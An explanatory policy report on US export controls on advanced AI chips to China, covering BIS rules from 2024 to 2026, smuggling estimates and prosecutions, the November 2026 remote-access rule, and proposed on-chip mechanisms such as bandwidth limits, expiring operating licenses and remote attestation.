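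On December 2, 2024, BIS issued rules controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). The control applied to memory sold separately, which Chinese chip designers needed for their own processors, so it did not affect the H20. BIS also added two "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. On the same day, it added 140 organizations to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a license even for goods others can buy freely, as *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reported.

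The January 2025 rule that briefly controlled model weights was mostly about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips could leak to China from any country, even an ally, and that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy them in places without controls. It therefore extended the license requirement for chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. The 18 close partners could buy almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Every other country received a quota of about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) through 2027. A cluster of 25,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in four months, would have used half of it. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year didn't count toward the quota, and companies that met strict security conditions could apply to build larger data centers.

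The quota would have made large-scale smuggling harder by limiting how many chips a country could receive and pass on. But the rule also put Poland, Switzerland and India in the restricted middle group. Industry and several partner governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took 18 months to replace the quota rule. That rule had absorbed the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so when BIS stopped enforcing it, the older requirement unintentionally appeared to lapse too, according to Feith's written Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which Trump had repeatedly said no Chinese buyer should have. On May 31,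 BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that these subsidiaries did need a license, and traced the requirement to November 2023. If so, the sales were illegal all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's later claims about past deals "contestable". Either way, exporters could not have learned whether a license was required from anything BIS published in the year before the guidance.

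### Selling to China again

Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, and in July it allowed sales again. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much larger concession. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is therefore also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the 2023 limit.

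BIS wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register are fairly strict on paper. Exports must not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to users in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States.

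Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reported that the government then licensed sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

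China itself did much to block the H200 chips that the US had approved for sale there. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic processors, and in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

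### The rules in December 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has been investigated over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

BIS had already released a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and formally abolished the quota rule. The position in early December is as follows:

- **China, the other arms-embargoed countries, and companies based there.** Every advanced chip needs a license. BIS reviews H200-class chips case by case, while the stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* notes.
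- **The other countries covered since 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.** Advanced chips need a license. BIS added the five new countries because of the risk of diversion, and it exempts American companies operating there if the exporter reports the shipments.
- **Everywhere else, including Japan and most of Europe.** An ordinary buyer needs no license, but a data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies does.

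Congress may soon go further. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, Eastland reported the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One is the Chip Security Act, on checking where chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As introduced, it would also give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licenses and a chance to block them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The ban would bind the president directly, but the power to block licenses would be weaker. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so it would usually need two-thirds of both houses.

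The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American companies are limited in what they can sell to China, but Dutch and Japanese suppliers sell tools there that American rules don't cover. Under the bill, the United States would press those governments to adopt matching controls and, if they refused, use its authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands has a clear reason to resist.

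### How many chips get through?

Smuggled chips are not declared to customs, so all estimates of diversion rely on indirect evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used press reports and similar clues to estimate in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A later analysis cited by Feith puts the total for the whole period through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", with a median of about 660,000, which would be a third of all the AI computing power in China.

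The two figures are closer than they look. The later one covers more years and measures computing power rather than the number of chips, so a single Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s. Still, the top of its range is more than five times the bottom. The analysis found that smuggling is large and that nobody knows how large, and quoting only the median leaves out most of that finding.

Court cases provide firmer evidence about methods. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to prosecutors, people in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large California maker of AI servers, and two other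 people connected with the company. They allege a plan to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China through Malaysia. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, that money would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips. The charges are unproven, but a case of that size makes the higher estimates easier to believe. It also casts doubt on Huang's claim, repeated for years, that there was no evidence of chip smuggling.

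Huawei allegedly used front companies to order more than 2 million chips from TSMC rather than smuggling Nvidia's, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. BIS's new rule also makes it harder for unapproved designers to have such chips made.

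Researchers recently reported numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. The patterns support earlier claims by US officials, but they can't show where the chips were, or whether the developer smuggled them, bought them through a subsidiary or rented them abroad.

### Did the controls slow China down?

Feith, who favors tighter controls, makes the best case that the controls have worked. He cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei will produce only 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents" in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has about two and a half times the power of an H100, so Huawei's output would equal perhaps 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. If most of the 900,000 chips licensed for Chinese companies by May were H200s,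 those licenses alone covered more than twice the computing power Huawei could produce in the year. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that chips are their main constraint.

Chinese models have fallen behind much less than Chinese hardware. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the American leaders by only four to seven months. Efficient training methods, H800s bought before the 2023 revision, smuggled chips and rented chips partly explain this. When BIS restricted rented computing power in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His complaint suggests that chips matter and that Chinese companies had been able to use them until then. The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive and limited how many people it can serve, but they have not kept China from building models close to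 the frontier.

Critics reply that the controls have backfired by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) makes a similar argument for leaving the new restrictions out of the defense bill. CSIS notes that Beijing used earlier controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway.

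The H200 episode was a partial test of this dispute, and the result favors Feith. Washington offered a chip far better than anything China could make in quantity, and Beijing held back most of the shipments to protect its own industry. Selling more American chips can't do much to discourage Chinese chipmaking if the Chinese government won't let them in. A critic could fairly answer that the controls are what made Beijing so wary of American suppliers, but lifting them now would not restore the old trust. Chinese chipmakers also need some equipment that they can't buy even with more revenue. The Netherlands has kept its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China since 2019, and Huawei's small output suggests that this has been a serious obstacle.

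The cost to American companies is currently small. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for every chip the company could make. If supply catches up with demand, the lost Chinese sales will reduce Nvidia's revenue and leave it less money for research.

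### The problem of knowing where chips go

Nearly all the failures described here happened after a chip had left its maker. BIS has to send someone to find out where a chip has gone, and it has very few people to do this. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million to enforce every American control on goods with both civilian and military uses, and one officer abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Enforcement is also slow. Authorities investigated Megaspeed for more than two years. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but BIS did not blacklist it until November 2026.

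Congress could give BIS more investigators, as CSIS recommends, or better information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed and sent to the House, would pay for tips. A whistleblower whose information leads to a penalty would receive 10% to 30% of the fine, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Paying for tips is a promising way to expose schemes like the one alleged at Super Micro, since dozens of people may handle the orders, labels and shipping papers. It would do less to expose smuggling through a warehouse abroad where everyone involved shares in the profits.

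If chips could report their own location, enforcement would depend less on informants and inspectors. BIS asked companies about technical solutions as early as 2023, and the idea gained support as evidence of smuggling grew. The Chip Security Act would start with location checks, and Nvidia already offers customers optional software for this. CSIS warns that such checks can't replace investigators, because a Chinese military contractor may be using a chip that sits legally in a Singapore data center.

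## Can governments control computing power that is rented?

A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in another country. Its engineers log in to a data center in Malaysia, upload their code and training data, and download the trained model's weights. The chips stay in Malaysia, so nobody has shipped any hardware to China.

Export rules are poorly suited to rented computing power because they govern goods, software and technology that move to a new place or a new holder. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, since the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand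 became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects chips rented abroad to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, renting is about as important to Chinese developers as smuggling.

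In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), the rule that stopped sales of the H800, BIS also asked the public how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a powerful dual-use model, and whether providers could comply with rules on the subject. A provider can ask customers who they are, but finding out what they are doing with the chips is much harder.

### The proposal of January 2024

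On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rule relied on the president's emergency economic powers instead of export law, so it could apply even if nothing crossed a border. The rule's identity checks came from an order Trump signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers to launch attacks. Biden's October 2023 order added the AI provisions.

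If a company in Vietnam had wanted to open an account, the provider would have had to collect its name, address, email, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and verify its identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. If the company had then arranged to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the arrangement to the Commerce Department within 15 days. The department could also have barred a particular foreign customer, or restricted accounts from a country where hackers often abused American services.

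The Commerce Department was to decide which models were large enough to report. Until it did, Biden's order counted a training run only if it exceeded both the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for models and its threshold for clusters. A foreign customer could therefore have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on 25,000 H100s without triggering a report, because the cluster would have been too small.

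Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost. The proposal covered nearly every kind of rented computing, including free trials, so a provider would have had to verify someone hosting a small website as well as someone renting thousands of AI chips. It would also have had to check its American customers, at least enough to establish that they weren't foreign. Providers warned that customers would move to foreign competitors that asked fewer questions, and that collecting so much personal information would invade privacy and conflict with other countries' laws. These were good objections to checking everyone, but applying the rule only to rentals above a minimum size would have addressed most of them, since a company renting 1,000 AI chips already negotiates a contract and expects questions.

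Providers generally promise not to look at their customers' data, and many customers encrypt it. The industry therefore argued that a provider subject to the reporting duty couldn't reliably recognize a training run, let alone judge whether the resulting model would be good at hacking.

BIS had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the basis for requiring reports on training runs but left Trump's 2021 order on identity checks in place.

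### Why Congress was asked for new authority

The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal applied to American providers. BIS would normally control what a Malaysian company does with American chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a license when someone in China uses a controlled chip over a network, as it does when someone ships the chip there.

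Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2024. The House passed it that September, but the Senate didn't vote on it. Lawler introduced a new version in 2025, telling Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Associated Press). The House passed that version in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Senate had not passed it by early December, and it is not one of the three bills that senators are attaching to the annual defense bill. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

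In the meantime, BIS stretched its existing powers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for military intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction. A red flag obliges an exporter to investigate before going ahead, but it does not ban the export. The exporter could plausibly resolve it by showing that the customer was, for example, an online retailer.

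### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released a much broader rule on November 16, 2026. Tang reported that it took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as November 19, when the Federal Register published it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale take the unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, which rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to that controversy.

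The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if two conditions hold:

- The data center gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
- The supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

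The rule adds up TPP, the measure that BIS uses for individual chips, over all the chips that such customers can use. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer could not realistically complete a training run of that size without a license. But in a little over seven months, the same chips could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. A developer just under the limit could therefore still train a good model if it could wait that long and the data center had no other Chinese customers using up the allowance.

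A supplier must obtain the results of the data center's own customer checks, including whether a customer registered outside China has Chinese owners. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese customer that rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company.

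The rule also applies after the sale. For example, a Japanese operator could buy 5,000 H100s for local customers without a license. If it rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary a year later, it would need a license even though the chips hadn't moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the original supplier would have been required to warn the operator of this.

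Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items in an online shop, are exempt as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. American companies get no exemption for data centers they run abroad.

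The new rule in effect exempts American providers' data centers in the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has never been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents it. The 2024 proposal would have applied to these data centers, at least for identity checks and reports. The omission is less dangerous because the US government can investigate an American provider far more easily than a foreign one, but the new rule doesn't require the provider to find out who is renting.

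### A rule that BIS dates back to 2023

BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal for years. Its October 2023 rule required a license to export chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads those words as covering any data center where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

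The two tests can produce opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s, it uses 60% of the capacity, which meets the older test as BIS now reads it, but the 600 chips total only 9.5 million TPP, too little to meet the new test. If it rents 4,000 of 10,000, the chips total more than 63 million TPP, which meets the new test, but 40% of the capacity is too little to meet the older one.

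The phrase "for an entity" can mean what BIS says it means, but it is much harder to believe that exporters should have read it that way in 2023, when BIS's published advice was that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its rules. As recently as May 2026, BIS told bona fide data center operators that its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries didn't require them to stop using their chips (BIS 2026).

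WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the new test, because the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law. BIS has fairly clear authority to require a license to ship chips to a particular data center, because it has long controlled exports according to their use. Its authority to treat a new rental contract as a "transfer" of chips that stay in their racks is more doubtful. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an existing data center would violate by continuing without a license. Operators that do so may "face future export restrictions", so the practical threat is that they won't be able to buy the next generation of chips.

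### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows a lot about a customer's work without reading any of it. It knows how many chips the customer has rented, which kind, for how long and how they are connected, because it bills for them. It can also measure the chips' power use and the traffic between them.

A provider can rule out most large training runs from the number of chips a customer rents and the length of the rental. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 100 days can perform at most 4.3 × 10^25 operations, even if the chips run at full speed throughout, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The industry was right that a provider can't judge what a model will be able to do, but a provider can enforce a limit on the amount of computation without making that judgment.

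It is harder to tell which of the remaining customers are training AI models. In a traditional training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and regularly exchange results, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of users. But weather simulations can also keep many chips working in step, and some newer training methods look more like ordinary use because the model generates large amounts of text and learns from its own attempts. A provider could use these patterns to decide which customers to question, but the patterns alone wouldn't prove much.

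If a customer used confidential computing, the provider couldn't distinguish a model of viral proteins from one that writes advertisements, because encryption would hide the content of the work. The provider could still see how many chips the customer used and for how many hours. Encryption would therefore defeat a rule against training dangerous biology models in the cloud but barely affect the November rule, which depends on quantity and the customer's nationality.

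Splitting the work is a better way around that rule. A Chinese developer could use several front companies to rent 500 H100s each from different providers, and each provider would see only its own share. BIS counts data centers together if they operate as one pool, even over a digital link, but an operator may not know that its customer has linked them. Slow connections between cities would hamper training but would hardly affect serving a finished model, since each copy can answer its own users. A government that collected reports from every provider could look for front companies with the same owners or payment accounts. This is an advantage of the 2024 approach that the November rule mostly loses.

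Small-scale misuse also falls below a limit of 758 H100s. Someone with stolen or published weights can run a trillion-weight model on about 25 chips. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have recorded who rented the chips, which might help investigators afterward, but the provider would have had little reason to suspect anything at the time.

A cloud provider keeps the machines it rents out, so it can suspend an account, stop the customer's programs or disconnect the servers within minutes, without any special function in the chip. The seller of a chip can't do this once the buyer has installed it. Cutting off a customer doesn't recover weights they have already downloaded, so it works best early in a training run.

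These controls depend on the provider being willing to check its customers and act on what it finds. A foreign operator that earns most of its revenue from Chinese customers has a strong reason to accept a front company's paperwork, and one that is part of a smuggling scheme can fabricate it. BIS can refuse to let such an operator buy more chips, but to catch it, the agency needs evidence that the operator can't falsify.

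## What could be built into a chip to limit dangerous use?

Controls built into a chip would give its seller or a government some of the power that a cloud provider already has over how its chips are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sorts the designs by purpose. Some would let governments or auditors see how a developer is building its models, and others would enforce rules on high-risk development.

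In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies for ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train dangerous models. The request was part of the rule that ended sales of the H800 to China, and the bureau suggested that it could exempt chips with such a limit from its export controls. An exemption could have let Nvidia keep selling fast chips to Chinese companies that needed only a few hundred of them.

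### A limit on how many chips can work together

BIS described a possible design in which a product would contain a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate with each other at full speed. Traffic between the set and anything outside it could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would hold a secret key in a tamper-proof component and use it to sign messages, so the chips could recognize members of their own set.

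The limit would work because chips that train a model together have to keep combining their results. If several sets of chips are training a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each full exchange of updates involves 2 terabytes of data.

- At 50 GB/s, an exchange takes 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 seconds.
- At 1 GB/s, it takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

If the training run needs 100,000 exchanges, they take 46 days at the faster speed and more than six years at the slower one. Engineers can reduce some of this delay by compressing the updates or by continuing to calculate while the updates are being sent, but a fiftyfold difference is hard to overcome with these methods.

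A buyer could still train a model on a single set. At 40% of capacity, 256 H100s would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations, but less than two years to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. Chips two and a half times as fast could match that smaller total in under nine months. A fixed limit on the number of chips therefore becomes looser with each generation of hardware.

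BIS did not intend to restrict small and medium-sized training runs. But a set of 256 H100s could exceed 10^23 operations, the threshold in Biden's order for specialized biology models, in 11 days. It could also run ten copies of a stolen trillion-weight model. The design addresses only the training of large general-purpose models, and it has a serious weakness even for that purpose.

In traditional training, all the chips exchange updates after every step. Newer methods let each set of chips work alone for many steps before sharing its results. If the sets in the example exchanged updates once every 500 steps, they would need 200 exchanges instead of 100,000, and the 1 GB/s limit would delay them by less than five days. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary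 internet connections. Those models are a hundredth the size of the one in the example, so they don't prove that the method works at the frontier. Still, training methods keep improving, and a limit built into a chip's silicon can't be updated to keep up with them.

Ansari also found no quantitative study of what limit would block frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing. The 1 GB/s figure was an illustration, and nobody has built a chip with such a limit.

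Kulp and colleagues at RAND addressed BIS's question in a working paper in January 2024. As Ansari describes it, their "Fixed Set" proposal is close to BIS's example, since fast links would work only among chips authorized in advance. The H100 already has the fast links but doesn't restrict which chips can use them. RAND's other proposal, "Offline Licensing", would work however the chips communicate, because it controls whether each chip runs at full speed.

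### Licenses that expire

An operating license is a digital key that a chip's owner has to renew, much like a software subscription. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published the same month as RAND's paper, proposed such licenses for data center chips. Each chip would have a "security module", a protected component that can block the rest of the chip from operating. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, has worked out a detailed circuit for checking licenses. Combining the two designs, a renewal would go roughly as follows:

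1. The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key into the chip's permanent memory. This key can check a signature but can't produce one, so a thief who extracts it still can't forge a license.
2. Before the license runs out, the chip generates a random number. The owner sends the number to the licensor, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator.
3. If the licensor approves, it signs the number and returns it. The signature is useless for other chips or later renewals, which will have different numbers.
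4. The chip checks the signature. In CNAS's design, the security module also checks that the firmware is up to date, so an owner can't keep an old version with a known flaw.
5. If a check fails, the chip stops or slows down. Under RAND's proposal, it falls to 1% of its normal computing performance.

At 1% of normal speed, a cluster of 25,000 chips does the work of 250, and a four-month training run takes more than 30 years. The messages are short, so an owner could carry them in and out of an isolated data center without connecting the chips to the internet.

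Petrie's version replaces the single security module with thousands of tiny ones spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. An attacker who disabled one would still face all the others. Each module takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. According to Ansari, the weakness is that the modules sit exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective barrier around them.

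The license period limits how much computation smuggled chips can do before they stop working. Suppose a smuggler obtains 25,000 H100s just after their owner has renewed the licenses. If the licenses last 90 days, the chips can perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations, most of a 10^26 training run. One-week licenses would still allow 6 × 10^24, about what Kimi K2.5 required. Only very frequent renewals would prevent a large, well-organized buyer from doing serious training, and they would make honest owners more dependent on the licensor.

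A license also does not show what the chip is doing. A front company with convincing papers would get its licenses renewed, which is why CNAS wanted a system for tracking who owns the chips, with inspections where necessary. Licenses would be most useful once the authorities had a suspect. Cutting off sales to Megaspeed, for example, did not affect the chips it already had, but if those chips had needed operating licenses, refusing renewal could have stopped them from working.

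### Reports that a regulator can check

The compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act rely on developers to count their own computing operations. Remote attestation could make those counts verifiable. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, then computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the software loaded on it. Changing a single line of the software would change the fingerprint.

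A remote verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't answer with an old report from when the chip was running approved software.

This alone would not stop the owner from altering the program after the report. The software therefore runs in a "trusted execution environment", the protected area of a processor that confidential computing relies on. Neither the rest of the computer nor its owner can read or change what is inside. CNAS proposed using such environments to let developers prove facts about their work without revealing the work.

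Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and wants to show that it stayed below 10^26. It could run the training in trusted environments alongside a counting program that the regulator had approved, and the chips would sign the final count. The regulator would learn the number of operations without seeing the weights or the training text. A developer might similarly prove which data it used, as CNAS suggests when discussing the lower threshold for biology models. A cloud provider that can't read a customer's encrypted work could ask for a signed statement about the data and leave the encryption in place.

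The statement would cover only the chips that took part. If the developer moved the weights to another cluster and trained them for a further 5 × 10^25 operations, the original count would still be accurate, but the model would have passed the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would need a list of the developer's chips, or a count that follows the model from one cluster to the next.

There are practical obstacles too. According to Ansari, the H100's trusted environment did not support work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation would add broader support, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have expanded attestation functions. Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, judged that a provider could not yet verify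 the details of a workload without seeing the customer's code or data.

The H100 also has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, which Nvidia designed to help engineers find faults. A regulator could adapt them fairly cheaply, but an owner could falsify the numbers through the firmware, so the counters are better suited to checking companies that cooperate.

### From commercial features to a control

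Many of the necessary parts are already in ordinary products. CNAS notes that an iPhone uses protected hardware to block unauthorized apps, and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centers. Some online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Intel has sold licenses that unlock extra features in its processors, a commercial arrangement quite close to RAND's Offline Licensing.

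Nvidia's data center chips have factory-installed certificates that can sign reports on power use, temperature, configuration and network delays, according to CafeF's Vietnamese report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which collects these reports, covers more than 100,000 chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the service, mainly to verify which chips they have and where. Because the signed data describe the machine rather than the model, they could help find a missing server but wouldn't identify a dangerous training run.

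These products differ from a government control mainly in that their owners want them to work. Google, for example, checks its own chips to detect tampering. A smuggler would try to defeat such a check, and few commercial designs can withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip.

CNAS considered three settings, which it called minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the first, existing features might be enough, as with a university that intends to follow its export license. In the second, a company with a reputation to protect might cheat if it expected to get away with it. Tamper-evident chips could deter it, provided that inspectors occasionally looked at them. In the third, a military laboratory that refuses all inspections doesn't care about leaving traces, so only a tamper-proof chip would help.

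CNAS proposed a rollout that would move from easier settings to harder ones. Companies would first use a firmware update to add a basic operating license to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. This was the quickest option because it didn't require a new chip. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, followed by tamper-proof hardware in later generations. Throughout the rollout, the government would pay outsiders to find flaws and grant export licenses according to how secure each product had proved.

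CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. If they had started immediately, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, which puts widespread coverage between mid-2029 and early 2032. These dates assume that the companies would make a serious effort, although no law required them to.

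The government would have to give chipmakers a reason to add security features. CNAS suggested "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise better access to foreign markets for chips with specified security features. This develops the exemption that BIS floated in 2023. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later proposal from rebuilding.tech, relies more on pressure, since it would keep the current controls and extend them only for less secure chips. Nvidia would probably prefer the CNAS version. But the government would have found it hard to keep a promise of access to China through the policy reversals of 2025, and a company planning a chip years ahead would have had good reason to doubt it.

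### Rules that can change after the sale

A fixed limit in a chip will become outdated as training methods improve, like the fixed thresholds that MIRI criticized, and replacing the chips each time would be very expensive. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, whose rules could change through software updates. Two of the four researchers worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

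An August 2024 design puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure, general-purpose processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

The secure processor could enforce many kinds of rules, such as limiting the total operations in a training run, requiring a valid license for large jobs, or making a standard safety test part of training. Petrie and colleagues left the choice of rules to governments. If governments agreed on a limit of 10^26 operations and later wanted to lower it to 10^25, an update could change the limit on every chip in use, whereas changing BIS's cap would require new hardware.

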